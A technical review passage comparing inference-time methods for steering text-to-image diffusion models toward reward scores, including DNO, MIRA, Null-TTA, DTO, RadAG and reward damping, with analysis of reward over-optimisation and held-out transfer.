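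Noise optimisation can reach starting noise that random sampling would almost never produce. For a 512 × 512 image, the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 values. Along any fixed direction in that space, the coordinate of ordinary noise follows a standard Gaussian, so it exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. An optimiser that follows the gradient can move the noise 6 units in a few dozen steps. The noise still looks ordinary afterwards, because its expected squared length rises by only 36, while that of ordinary noise varies around 16,384 with a standard deviation of 181. Shifting every draw this way gives a KL divergence of 6²/2 = 18 from ordinary noise, compared with 4.30 for choosing the best of 200 draws.

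### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network's output changes a lot. Gradients are good at finding such changes because they can combine a very large number of tiny effects. Near a given image, the reward is roughly linear:

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d

Suppose each of the d values in the image changes by the same small amount ε, up or down, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the score with respect to the i-th value. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by ε√(g₁² + … + g_d²). If each change has the same sign as its gᵢ, all the effects add up, and the score rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|). When the gᵢ all have the same size, the second change is √d times the first, which is about 887 times for a 512 × 512 colour image with 786,432 values.

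This calculation doesn't force neighbouring pixels to change in the same direction, so it can produce a fine, high-frequency pattern that a person sees as faint texture or doesn't see at all. Ye and colleagues attribute both DNO's high scores and what they call "texture collapse" in its images to such patterns.

Noise optimisation can't set pixels freely, because every change passes through the sampler and the decoder. The sampler also weakens fine changes to the starting noise more than coarse ones. Ye and colleagues fitted a power law to SDXL in which a change at 32 times the frequency has about 11% of the effect. These limits reduce the risk of adversarial patterns but don't remove it, since such a pattern can work at a very low amplitude.

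*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a control experiment that skipped the sampler and followed the reward's gradient on the finished image. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, the seen reward was HPSv2 and the prompts were the 400 in HPSv2's test set. HPSv2 rose from 23.48 to 34.06, while the held-out ImageReward rose from 0.015 to 0.255. The best of ten ordinary samples scored lower on HPSv2, at 27.48, but higher on ImageReward, at 0.565.

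Gradient steps on the finished image raised HPSv2 by 10.58 points and ImageReward by 0.240, while best-of-ten selection raised HPSv2 by 4.00 points and ImageReward by 0.550. Both procedures start from the same unsteered images, so the standard deviations in the formula for transfer cancel in the ratio of their transfers. Transfer to ImageReward was therefore about a sixth as large with the gradient steps as with selection. It was still positive, so the changes were not purely adversarial.

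### Penalising improbable noise

DNO penalises noise that is improbable under the Gaussian distribution. The simplest such penalty uses the Gaussian's log density, −|z|²/2 plus a constant, which depends only on the length of the noise z. It would miss noise in which every value equals 1, because that noise has a typical length, even though random draws would almost never look like it. A better penalty would also test the average of the values and the correlations between them.

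Such tests can catch obvious patterns, but not every rare image. With a deterministic sampler, images that make up one in a billion of the generator's outputs come from one in a billion noise draws, and those noises need not share any simple statistical feature. The shift of 6 units described above would pass a test of length and, for most directions, a test of the average too.

Zhai and colleagues used DNO with its penalty switched on, and it still produced the picture without a fly. When they rewarded darkness, DNO produced an almost black image without the white cat it should have contained.

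### MIRA's constraint on the image

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the penalty should apply to images instead of noise. To support this, they show that two noises can be close together and still lead to very different images. Their proof replaces the generator with a one-dimensional sampler that multiplies the current value by θ at each of T steps and adds Gaussian noise of variance s²:

x_{t−1} = θ x_t + ε_t

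Starting from z, the final value has mean θᵀz and variance s²(θ²ᵀ − 1)/(θ² − 1). For two starting values z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the outputs is therefore

KL = θ²ᵀ(θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)² / (2s²(θ²ᵀ − 1))

For |θ| > 1 and many steps, this approaches (θ² − 1)(z₁ − z₂)²/(2s²). A large θ can make it large even if z₁ and z₂ are close.

The proof doesn't fully support the conclusion. For any fixed generator, θ is also fixed, and the divergence shrinks to 0 as the two noises approach each other, so a tight enough limit on the distance could work for that generator. The result also concerns distance from the original noise, whereas DNO's penalty depends on how probable the noise is, and two independent random draws are far apart even though both are probable. Still, the practical advice is sensible, because a limit on noise controls the image only indirectly.

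Their method, MIRA, adds a penalty that is meant to approximate the KL divergence between the images from the optimised noise z and those from the original noise z₀. They derive it as follows:

1. Replace the divergence between final images with the divergence between whole sampling paths, which is at least as large.
2. Write each sampling step as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ_t. Its log probability contains −|x_t − μ|²/(2σ_t²).
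3. Take the gradient of that log probability, called the score function, which is s = −(x_t − μ)/σ_t². The term in step 2 then equals −σ_t²|s|²/2.
4. Add these terms along the path, do the same for the original noise and subtract.

With the factor of ½ absorbed into the weight β, the loss that MIRA minimises is

−r(x₀) + β Σ σ_t² (|s(x_t | z₀)|² − |s(x_t | z)|²)

The derivation evaluates both score functions on the same path. The published algorithm instead computes the first sum once, on the path from the original noise. The difference is no longer guaranteed to bound the KL divergence, and it can fall below 0, which lowers the loss instead of raising it. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values in their plots to sampling error and leave the accuracy of the approximation to future work.

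### What MIRA gained

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 rounds of optimisation. Each column below comes from separate runs on the 45 animal prompts, with the reward named in that column as the seen reward. Brightness and darkness are simple pixel properties, included as stress tests.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
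| Unsteered | 5.367 | 0.278 | 20.390 | −0.123 | 0.087 |
| Best of 50 | 6.111 | 0.321 | 21.365 | 0.105 | 0.353 |
| DNO | 9.044 | 0.287 | 25.568 | 0.945 | 1.044 |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 0.285 | 21.161 | 0.805 | 0.894 |

MIRA achieved less than half of DNO's gain on the Aesthetic Score and PickScore. On all three rewards meant to reflect human taste, it scored below the best of 50 ordinary samples, which took about a third of the time (1.64 minutes against 5). It scored far above best-of-50 on brightness and darkness. Very bright and very dark pictures are rare among ordinary samples, so picking the best of 50 is unlikely to produce one, but following the reward's gradient can.

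Zhai and colleagues measured how far steering had moved the images by comparing them with 900 unsteered ones using CMMD, a distance between two sets of CLIP features. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. Their own approximation of the KL divergence gave the same ranking, but MIRA minimises that quantity, so CMMD is the fairer test. However, MIRA raised the Aesthetic Score by only 0.28 points, compared with 3.68 for DNO, and DNO might have drifted just as little if it had stopped at the same score. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early would preserve more of the CLIPScore but give up some reward, and they report no comparison of drift at equal reward.

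They also treat a reward that rises with the number of sampling steps as a sign of hacking. DNO's Aesthetic Score rose with more steps, while MIRA's stayed nearly flat. But the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so more steps also give DNO more values to optimise. A higher score would be expected whether or not the images got worse.

CLIPScore is the held-out reward in these experiments. With the Aesthetic Score as the seen reward, CLIPScore was 25.96 for MIRA, 24.07 for best-of-50 and 22.96 for DNO. The comparison doesn't include a CLIPScore for unsteered images, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show whether steering improved the held-out reward. It also lists an Aesthetic Score of 6.044 for best-of-50, while the main table of rewards lists 6.111.

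The strongest evidence for MIRA comes from paired comparisons of images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, judged some of them, and volunteers judged others:

| Generator and seen reward | MIRA compared with | Judge | Win rate for MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, Aesthetic Score | DNO | Volunteers | 80.30% |
| SD 1.5, Aesthetic Score | DNO | GPT-4o | 80.00% |
| SD 1.5, Aesthetic Score | Unsteered | GPT-4o | 60.00% |
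| SD 1.5, Aesthetic Score | Best of 50 | GPT-4o | 62.00% |
| SD 1.5, Aesthetic Score | Best of 50, equal time | GPT-4o | 53.33% |
| SD 1.5, Aesthetic Score | DAS, equal time | GPT-4o | 37.78% |
| SDXL, HPSv2 | DNO | Volunteers | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo, HPSv2 | ReNO | Volunteers | 63.35% |

The 100 volunteers chose the picture they would rather receive for the prompt, weighing faithfulness against looks as they saw fit. A tie counted as half a win. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they preferred MIRA to DNO four times out of five, despite MIRA's much lower Aesthetic Score. With HPSv2 on SDXL, MIRA's advantage was much smaller. This may be because HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, so there is less to gain from dropping the subject, but the generator also changed.

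The human comparisons leave out unsteered images and best-of-n, so the evidence for those comes from GPT-4o. Its instructions were to choose the image that maximised the seen reward, which was identified by name, without departing from the prompt. At lower priority, it was to avoid images that were overly vibrant, extremely sharpened, or completely black or white. These are typical faults of DNO, so the instructions favoured a method that avoids them.

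GPT-4o's preference for MIRA over unsteered images is also uncertain. A 60% win rate over 45 prompts is 27 wins, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. DNO won 42% of its comparisons with unsteered images. The results are good evidence that MIRA avoids DNO's failures, but they don't show that it beats selection on the Aesthetic Score. GPT-4o preferred DAS, the tempered particle method, to MIRA when both had the same time.

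### Optimising the empty prompt

Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, leave the noise alone and optimise part of the generator's text input. (They are not the team behind DAS.) Their method, Null-TTA, makes use of classifier-free guidance, which combines a prediction for the prompt c with one for an empty prompt. The generator receives the empty prompt as a set of numbers φ, its embedding. Null-TTA replaces φ with an adjusted version φ′:

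ε̂ = ε(x, φ′) + s (ε(x, c) − ε(x, φ′))

At s = 5, the empty-prompt prediction has a weight of −4, so a small change to φ′ can have a large effect. At every sampling step, Null-TTA adjusts φ′ by gradient ascent on the look-ahead's reward minus penalties for changing the prediction ε̂ and φ′ itself. It then draws three candidates for the next, slightly cleaner image and keeps the one with the best look-ahead reward. Null-TTA uses strong penalties and few gradient steps early on, when the look-ahead is poor, then weakens the penalties and increases the number of steps to a chosen maximum.

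Kim and colleagues argue that text embeddings form a meaningful space, so changing them alters what a picture shows and can't simply add noise that fools the reward. The space isn't small enough to guarantee this, since an embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 59,136 values, more than the starting noise. An optimised embedding also need not correspond to any text.

One of the paper's own tests suggests that the penalty accounts for much of the held-out gain. With HPSv2 as the seen reward, the default settings gave an HPSv2 score of 0.346 and an ImageReward score of 0.741. Weakening the penalty on φ′ to a fifth of its normal strength left HPSv2 almost unchanged at 0.340, but ImageReward fell to 0.303, slightly below the 0.332 of unsteered images. The held-out gain disappeared even though the optimisation was still working in the same embedding space.

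With PickScore as the seen reward, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts from HPSv2's dataset, the results were:

| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.218 | 0.339 | 5.232 | 0.279 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 0.396 | 5.075 | 0.290 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 0.871 | 5.382 | 0.289 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 0.946 | 5.431 | 0.294 |

Null-TTA has the highest score in every column. Relative to its gain in PickScore, it raised ImageReward about eight times as much as DNO but only half as much as DAS, which gained nearly as much ImageReward from less than half the rise in PickScore. DNO lowered the Aesthetic Score, although it raised HPSv2, which has the same base network as PickScore, about as much as DAS did.

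In a blind study, 16 people ranked images from the three steering methods in 800 comparisons. They placed Null-TTA first in 42.2% of cases, DNO in 30.9% and DAS in 26.9%. This confirms Null-TTA's advantage but puts DNO ahead of DAS, the reverse of ImageReward's ranking. The study did not include unsteered images, so it can't show whether people thought any of the methods improved the images.

Kim and colleagues also found that further optimisation of the Aesthetic Score or HPSv2 slightly lowered the held-out rewards. They describe this as success without over-optimisation because the losses were small, but the result still fits the usual definition of over-optimisation, in a mild form.

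The losses were much larger when the goal conflicted with good pictures. Kim and colleagues steered towards images that compress into small JPEG files, estimating the gradient by trying small random changes to φ′. Null-TTA cut the average file from 81 to 34 kB, and DNO cut it to 30 kB. All four held-out rewards fell below the unsteered level under both methods, with ImageReward dropping from 0.338 to −0.893 under Null-TTA and −1.541 under DNO. Simple pictures make small files, which can explain these drops without any error in the reward. MIRA also has a version for such rewards, which updates a pair of noises according to which one's image scores higher. In the published examples, MIRA's blue pig and yellow rabbit remain visible, while DNO's fade to almost nothing.

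### Optimising the network's predictions

Zhang and colleagues' Direct Trajectory Optimization (DTO) gives the optimiser more freedom. It first runs the sampler normally and stores the network's prediction ε_t from every step, then treats those predictions as variables it can change freely. If the sampler's rule is x_{t−1} = α_t x_t + β_t ε_t, the finished image is a weighted sum of the starting noise and all the stored predictions. The reward's gradient with respect to each prediction is then its gradient with respect to the finished image times a known constant.

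DTO doesn't need a backward pass through the generator, which makes it much faster. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an H100, it took 16.7 seconds per image, while DNO took 427. But the generator also no longer restricts the result, because with unconstrained predictions the weighted sum can equal any image.

DTO therefore pulls the predictions back after each gradient step. It runs the sampler again and, at every step, mixes the optimised prediction with a fresh one from the network:

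ε̂_t = ε′_t + w_t (ε_t − ε′_t)

Here ε′_t is the fresh prediction. The weight w_t is 0 at the start of sampling, rises to about a half by the middle and is 1 after that. The network therefore mostly determines the early steps, which settle the layout, and the optimised predictions determine the later ones.

Zhang and colleagues used HPSv2 as the seen reward and allowed ten gradient steps or ten candidates. Besides DNO, they tested DATE, which optimises the embedding of the prompt, and ReNeg, which learns an embedding to take the place of the empty prompt. VQAScore is a held-out measure of how well image and text match. It is the probability that a model which answers questions about pictures says yes when asked whether the image shows the prompt. The last column divides each method's transfer to ImageReward by that of best-of-ten. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 400 test prompts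 were:

| Method | HPSv2 | PickScore | CLIPScore | VQAScore | ImageReward | Relative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 23.48 | 20.72 | 28.98 | 70.36 | 0.015 | – |
| Best of 10 | 27.48 | 21.35 | 30.21 | 76.92 | 0.565 | 1.00 |
| ReNeg | 29.07 | 21.11 | 26.64 | 66.68 | 0.173 | 0.21 |
| DATE | 29.19 | 21.38 | 28.47 | 72.54 | 0.339 | 0.41 |
| DNO | 33.70 | 22.29 | 30.21 | 76.66 | 0.591 | 0.41 |
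| DTO | 40.75 | 23.41 | 30.51 | 79.20 | 0.702 | 0.29 |
| DTO without the pull-back | 44.49 | 23.42 | 26.98 | 71.42 | −0.038 | −0.02 |

ReNeg raised HPSv2 but lowered both CLIPScore and VQAScore below the unsteered level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that over-optimisation or instability caused the losses. However, they used a ready-made ReNeg embedding because the code for optimising one at inference time was not public. The losses are therefore weak evidence about methods such as Null-TTA that fit the embedding to each image.

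The last row shows why DTO needs the pull-back. Without it, HPSv2 rose another 3.7 points, but ImageReward fell below the unsteered level. FID, measured against photographs, was 135 for unsteered images, 131 for the full method and 236 without the pull-back. PickScore was the same with and without the pull-back, probably because it shares HPSv2's base network and kind of training data. A researcher who held out only PickScore would therefore have seen no harm.

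The same divide between related and less related judges is clearer with better generators. On Stable Diffusion 3, DTO raised HPSv2 six times as much as best-of-ten did, and PickScore five times as much. Their gains in ImageReward were almost equal, at 0.184 and 0.164, and did not differ significantly (p = 0.17). On a second benchmark with 1,600 prompts, DTO's ImageReward was within 0.007 of best-of-ten's for all three generators tested.

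The result was similar on Stable Diffusion 3 when PickScore was the seen reward. HPSv2 rose by 5.58 points under DTO and 1.39 under best-of-ten, but best-of-ten had the higher ImageReward (1.257 against 1.223 for DTO). Much of the gradient's gain over selection therefore appears only in rewards that resemble the seen one.

That extra gain may still reflect a real improvement that HPSv2 and PickScore both respond to and ImageReward misses. Two annotators rated 50 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images per method from 1 to 5 for quality and match to the prompt. DTO averaged 3.60, DNO 3.33, best-of-ten 3.31 and unsteered images 3.00. DNO was no better than best-of-ten in practice, although its HPSv2 score was 6 points higher. These ratings favour DTO, but the sample is small and best-of-ten took much less time. Selecting from 20 candidates took about as long as DTO and closed more than half of the gap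 in ImageReward, reaching 0.643.

When CLIPScore was the seen reward, DTO raised it to 45.62 on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 29.46 for unsteered images and 32.04 for best-of-ten selection. If these scores are cosines multiplied by 100, as their size suggests, DTO's score is a cosine of about 0.46, above the range of about 0 to 0.4 that the designers of CLIPScore observed for real photographs and captions. The held-out VQAScore also improved more under DTO than under best-of-ten (88.60 against 87.35), but DTO's gain over unsteered images was only 1.4 times that of best-of-ten on VQAScore, compared with about six times on CLIPScore.

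These transfers can't be compared with Null-TTA's, even though both papers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts from the same dataset. Unsteered images average about 0.34 on ImageReward in one paper and 0.015 in the other, so the prompts or the sampling settings must differ. DNO isn't a consistent baseline across papers either. When HPSv2 was the seen reward, DNO raised it by 0.9 points in Zhai and colleagues' tests, 9.6 in Kim and colleagues' and 10.2 in Zhang and colleagues'.

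### Steering away from a worse prediction

Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, bring the reward's gradient into a form of guidance that resembles classifier-free guidance. Their method computes the gradient with respect to the attention scores in one late block of the generator. These scores determine how much each part of the picture draws on every other part. RadAG changes them in the direction that lowers the reward, which produces a deliberately worse prediction v_adv. It then moves away from that prediction:

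v + w (v − v_adv)

where v is the ordinary prediction. To first order, if the worse prediction lowers the look-ahead's reward by Δ, this update raises it by wΔ. The backward pass stops at the chosen block, so RadAG took 30 to 40% less time than ordinary gradient guidance.

Jeon and Kim report held-out scores for every run in their main comparison, which covered 5,000 captions and two sizes of the generator FLUX.2-klein. On the smaller model, with PickScore as the seen reward, RadAG raised PickScore from 22.89 to 25.29 and the held-out ImageReward from 1.071 to 1.195. SVDD-PM, which selects among candidates at each step, reached 23.39 and 1.138. Here too, RadAG's use of the gradient brought a larger total gain on the held-out reward, but SVDD-PM gained 2.6 times as much ImageReward for each point of PickScore.

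With the Aesthetic Score as the seen reward, they held out ImageReward and two networks that rate how good a picture looks, Q-Align and NIMA. NIMA is a close relative of the seen reward, because it learned from the same competition photographs that supplied about 60% of the Aesthetic Score's training images. The results on the smaller model include SEG, a guidance method that blurs the attention and uses no reward during sampling:

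| Method | Aesthetic Score | Q-Align | NIMA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.292 | 2.871 | 5.125 | 1.071 |
| SEG | 5.464 | 3.101 | 5.323 | 1.145 |
| SVDD-PM | 5.570 | 3.040 | 5.241 | 1.079 |
| FreeDoM | 6.149 | 3.132 | 5.408 | 1.026 |
| RadAG | 6.521 | 3.110 | 5.328 | 1.107 |

FreeDoM, which repeats ordinary gradient guidance at some noise levels, lowered ImageReward on both model sizes. RadAG raised ImageReward slightly while reaching a higher Aesthetic Score, so strong steering did not always worsen prompt match.

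SEG nearly equalled RadAG on Q-Align and NIMA and beat it on ImageReward, although it hardly changed the Aesthetic Score. It also had the higher Q-Align score on the larger model (3.470 against 3.362). Moving away from a degraded prediction can evidently improve pictures even when no reward defines the degradation. Some of RadAG's held-out gain may therefore come from this kind of guidance rather than from the Aesthetic Score. A control that changed the same attention scores by the same amount in a random direction would help to separate the two effects.

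## When the sampler misses its own target

The earlier calculations of when a held-out reward rises or falls assumed that the sampler reaches the tilted distribution, but gradient guidance usually doesn't. Dandapanthula and Boffi claimed in June 2026 that this sampling error alone can cause over-optimisation, even when the reward is correct and as simple as closeness to a chosen point. If they are right, a better sampler could prevent some of the damage that researchers blame on reward models.

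### The average that guidance needs

Partway through sampling, a noisy image could still turn into many different finished images. To reach the tilted distribution, the sampler needs to know how well all of them would score. The Doob h-function summarises this:

h_t(x) = E[exp(λ r(X₁)) | X_t = x]

Here X_t is the noisy image at time t, X₁ is the finished image and λ is the steering strength. The function takes every finished image that x could still become, computes exp(λ r) for each, and averages the results according to how likely the generator is to produce each one. The sampler then adds this push to its velocity:

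½ g_t² ∇ₓ log h_t(x)

The factor g_t sets how much noise the random version of the sampler would add at time t. With g_t = √(2(1 − t)/t), the finished images follow the tilted distribution exactly.

No one can compute this average for a real generator, so samplers estimate it from k possible finished images:

ĥ_t(x) = (exp(λ r(X₁⁽¹⁾)) + … + exp(λ r(X₁⁽ᵏ⁾))) / k

Dandapanthula and Boffi call this the plug-in estimate and call the k images particles. All of these particles are look-aheads from one noisy image, unlike the parallel images in sequential Monte Carlo. Researchers usually keep k small because every particle takes extra computation. In the paper's tests on FLUX.1-dev, a guided image took 11 to 23 seconds with one particle and 37 to 76 seconds with eight.

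With one particle, the logarithm of the estimate is λ r(X₁). The sampler draws a new particle at each step, so random errors average out over many small steps. A systematic error remains because the sampler follows the average of a logarithm when it should follow the logarithm of an average.

### A Gaussian target

The size of this error is easy to calculate when the generator produces a single number from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and the reward is r(x) = −(x − a)², which peaks at a. Suppose that, given the current noisy value, the finished value has mean m and variance s². Then

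log h = −λ(m − a)² / (1 + 2λs²) + constant

while the one-particle estimate has an average logarithm of

−λ(m − a)² − λs²

The variance s² doesn't depend on the current value, so only the terms in (m − a)² affect the push. The one-particle push is 1 + 2λs² times as strong as the exact one. When s² is large, some possible outcomes already lie near a, and the exact average gives these the most weight, so a weaker push is enough. Near the end of sampling, s² approaches 0 and the two pushes converge.

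Ordinary gradient guidance, which scores the average look-ahead, makes the same error here because the slope of a quadratic reward at the average outcome equals the average of its slopes over all outcomes.

The table below describes the final distributions given by the paper's formulas. It lists how far the mean moves, as a share of the distance from μ to a, and how much of the original variance is left.

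| λσ² | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, one particle | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 126% | 14% | 0.2% |

Under weak steering the estimate is nearly right, but at λσ² = 1 it moves the mean past the reward's peak and leaves less than half the variance that the exact tilt would. A diversity measure would show this harm without a second reward.

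Part of this harm comes from steering harder than λ specifies. Take σ = 1, λ = 1 and a peak three standard deviations from the generator's mean. The average reward is −10 without steering, −1.33 under the exact tilt and −0.19 with the one-particle estimate. The KL divergence from the generator is 2.2 for the exact tilt and 5.8 for the estimate. An exact tilt with λ raised to about 4.5 would also reach −0.19, at a divergence of 4.4. So about three fifths of the extra divergence is needed for an exact tilt to reach the higher reward, and the rest adds no reward. Someone comparing the two at equal λ would attribute all of the extra divergence to the estimate.

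The ideal g_t grows without limit as t approaches 0, so practical samplers use a different noise schedule, which introduces a second error in the opposite direction. In the Gaussian example, this schedule moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance. The two errors partly cancel, but Dandapanthula and Boffi show that no practical schedule reproduces the tilted distribution.

### More particles, or a weaker push

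Adding particles brings the estimate closer to the exact average, but slowly. For the Gaussian target, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the results with k particles and with one particle can be paired so that the two in each pair differ by at most a constant times √(log k). The value of √(log k) is 1.4 for eight particles and 2.6 for a thousand.

The limit arises because the k-particle push is a weighted average over the particles. At best it can favour the most extreme particle, and the most extreme of k Gaussian draws lies only about √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean. But the error in the push grows in proportion to the distance from the reward's peak. Correcting a large error would therefore take an enormous number of particles, though the bound doesn't rule out correcting a small one with eight.

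Reward damping corrects the push directly. Since the one-particle push is 1 + 2λs² times too strong, the sampler divides λ by that factor:

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λs_t²), where s_t² = σ²(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²σ²)

For λ = σ = 1, the strength starts at a third of λ, reaches half of λ midway through sampling and approaches λ at the end. This schedule takes no extra computation and gives the exact tilt when the target is a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction.

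Images don't follow such a Gaussian, so the user has to tune σ as a constant. Setting σ = 0 turns damping off, and a larger σ weakens the early steering more. When Dandapanthula and Boffi tried a reward with two peaks, damping corrected only part of the excess concentration.

A lower constant λ would be simpler still. In the Gaussian example with λσ² = 1, one-particle guidance gives the correct variance if λ is cut to 55% of its value. The mean then moves 77% of the way to the peak, which is much closer to the correct 67% than 108% is. Most of the improvement thus comes from weaker steering, and the rest from the schedule.

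### Distant modes

Damping doesn't help when the best images lie in a distant mode, meaning a separate cluster of the generator's images. Suppose a noisy image would almost always finish in a nearby mode where λr = 0, but one time in a million would finish in a distant mode where λr = 20. The exact average of exp(λr) is about 1 + 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰, or 486. Nearly all of it comes from the distant mode, so exact guidance steers the image there. Eight particles have only an eight-in-a-million chance of including that mode, so in practice the estimate contains no information about it.

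The two-group example that showed how best-of-n differs from tilting also shows this failure. The reward is constant within each group, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Guidance with any finite number of particles therefore ends in the better group half the time, as unguided sampling does, however large the reward gap R between the groups.

Keeping the best of n guided samples raises the probability to 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, as it does for ordinary samples. This gives 75% for n = 2 and 99.6% for n = 8, and a simulation with 1,000 sets of samples gave 74.0% and 99.6%. The flat reward makes this an extreme case. With a smooth reward centred near one group, guidance did move samples toward that group, and selection moved them further.

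Best-of-n can miss the tilted distribution too. If λR = 1, the tilted distribution puts 73% of samples in the better group. Best-of-2 comes close to that share, and best-of-8 far exceeds it.

A test on a two-dimensional checkerboard shows both kinds of miss. The generator draws points evenly from 18 squares, and the reward is a smooth bump centred near the middle of the board. Dandapanthula and Boffi also drew exact samples from the tilted distribution for comparison, which is possible because the problem is so small. In the table, spread is the sum of the variances in the two directions, and each best-of-n row gives the result of selecting among guided samples.

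| Method | Mean reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One particle | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight particles | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4, damped | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Here the one-particle estimate has too low a reward and too much spread because many samples stay in distant squares. This is the reverse of the Gaussian result. Best-of-4 has the highest reward but less than a quarter of the correct spread, so ranking by seen reward alone would place it above the exact tilt. Adding damping brings best-of-4 close to the target on both measures, although n and the damping constant were free to vary.

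### Tests on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi then guided FLUX.1-dev with four rewards. Blueness compares the average blue value of an image with its red and green values. Masked brightness is the average brightness inside a circle at the top right, minus the average outside it. The other two rewards are ImageReward and the answer of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to a yes-or-no question about the image.

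The results for the first three rewards are images, four per setting. Undamped guidance toward masked brightness removed a welder from the scene, while damped guidance brightened the region and kept him. Undamped guidance toward blueness washed out a fox's orange fur and, for another prompt, lost an artist or her candles. The damped images were very blue but kept these details. With ImageReward, damped guidance produced the split scene specified in the prompt, with a miner above and below ground, but undamped guidance did not.

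The pictures have fewer obvious failures, but they don't show that damping brought the samples closer to the tilted distribution. An exact tilt toward blueness might also turn the fox blue at a high enough λ, and no one can compute the exact tilt of FLUX to check.

The settings also differed in how hard they steered. The implementation rescales each gradient to length 1, so λ sets the size of the push directly. It guides five of the 28 sampling steps, beginning near the start. The damping formula barely changes over the first half of sampling at the constants used, so if the guided steps were consecutive, the damped strength was almost fixed at its initial value. The last column below gives that value, calculated from the published settings:

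| Picture | Reward | Undamped λ | Lower constant λ | Initial damped λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welder | Masked brightness | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Artist | Blueness | 50 | 30 | 33 |
| Fox | Blueness | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Archaeologist | ImageReward | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| Miner | ImageReward | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Market | ImageReward | 50 | 30 | 67 |

In five of the six cases, the damped run steered more weakly than the undamped one. In four of those, it also steered more weakly than the run with a lower constant λ. Weaker steering, rather than the schedule itself, could therefore explain much of what the pictures show.

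The market picture is an exception because damping used the stronger push and still improved colour and brightness more evenly. In that test, the generator's prompt described a dull, washed-out market, while ImageReward scored the image against a prompt for a vibrant one. A comparison at equal seen reward, using a held-out measure such as GenEval, would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the strength.

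Only the vision-language test has numbers. The prompt described a roadside diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the question was whether the image clearly showed "ECLIPSE" as the main readable text. The table gives the model's average probability of "yes", from 20 images per method:

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
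| Guided, one particle | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guided, eight particles | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Guided, one particle, damped | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

The same model guided the sampling, chose the best images and scored them, so these are seen scores. The appendix reports no held-out measure for FLUX.

With undamped guidance, the average probability of "yes" fell from 0.781 to 0.626. The paper describes the guidance as hacking this reward, but over-optimisation would raise the seen score, so on these numbers the guidance failed. It followed the log-odds of "yes", whose average can rise while the average probability falls, but the table doesn't list the log-odds.

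Damped guidance scored clearly higher than undamped guidance, but its lead over unguided images was 0.045, only about one standard error. Choosing the best of 16 had a larger effect, raising the unguided score to 0.904. With that selection, all four methods scored nearly the same. The FLUX scores therefore support best-of-n more strongly than damping, but they come from a single prompt. Images for a second prompt, about a display reading "NEXT TRAIN MARS", showed a similar pattern.

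### Sharper look-aheads

A reward model may give a misleading gradient when it scores a blurry prediction of the final image. A flow map trained on the deterministic sampler's path can instead predict, in one or a few calls, the sharp image that the sampler would produce from the current noisy one.

Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, use this prediction in Flow Map Trajectory Tilting (FMTT). FMTT runs many images in parallel and pushes each one along the gradient of t · r(X_{t,1}(x)), where X_{t,1}(x) is the predicted final image. The factor t introduces the reward gradually. These pushes alone don't produce the tilted distribution, so each image also carries a weight exp(A), with

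A = ∫₀¹ r(X_{s,1}(x_s)) ds

Reweighting each image by exp(A), where A is the average predicted reward along the image's path, gives the exact tilt as the number of images goes to infinity. In a test on handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues steered 128 images at a time toward zeros. With the weights, all three look-aheads they tried, including one that scored the noisy image itself, matched the correct average reward to within the error bars. The flow-map look-ahead made the correction more efficient by keeping the weights more even.

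For text-to-image generation, Sabour and colleagues switched from weighted sampling to a search that keeps the highest-scoring images at intervals. The search has no stated target distribution, so its results can't show whether sampling exactly from a reward-tilted distribution keeps held-out measures from getting worse.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, abandon the tilted distribution altogether. Their method, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), follows a single image and looks for the pushes u_t that minimise

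∫₀¹ |u_t|² / (2λ) dt − r(x₁)

This trades the reward of the finished image x₁ against the total effort of the pushes. The exact solution depends on where the steered path will end, which isn't known during sampling. FMRG instead uses the endpoint predicted by the unsteered flow map, and pushes along the gradient of that endpoint's reward. This is the best push if steering is weak, or if the sampler will steer only for an instant.

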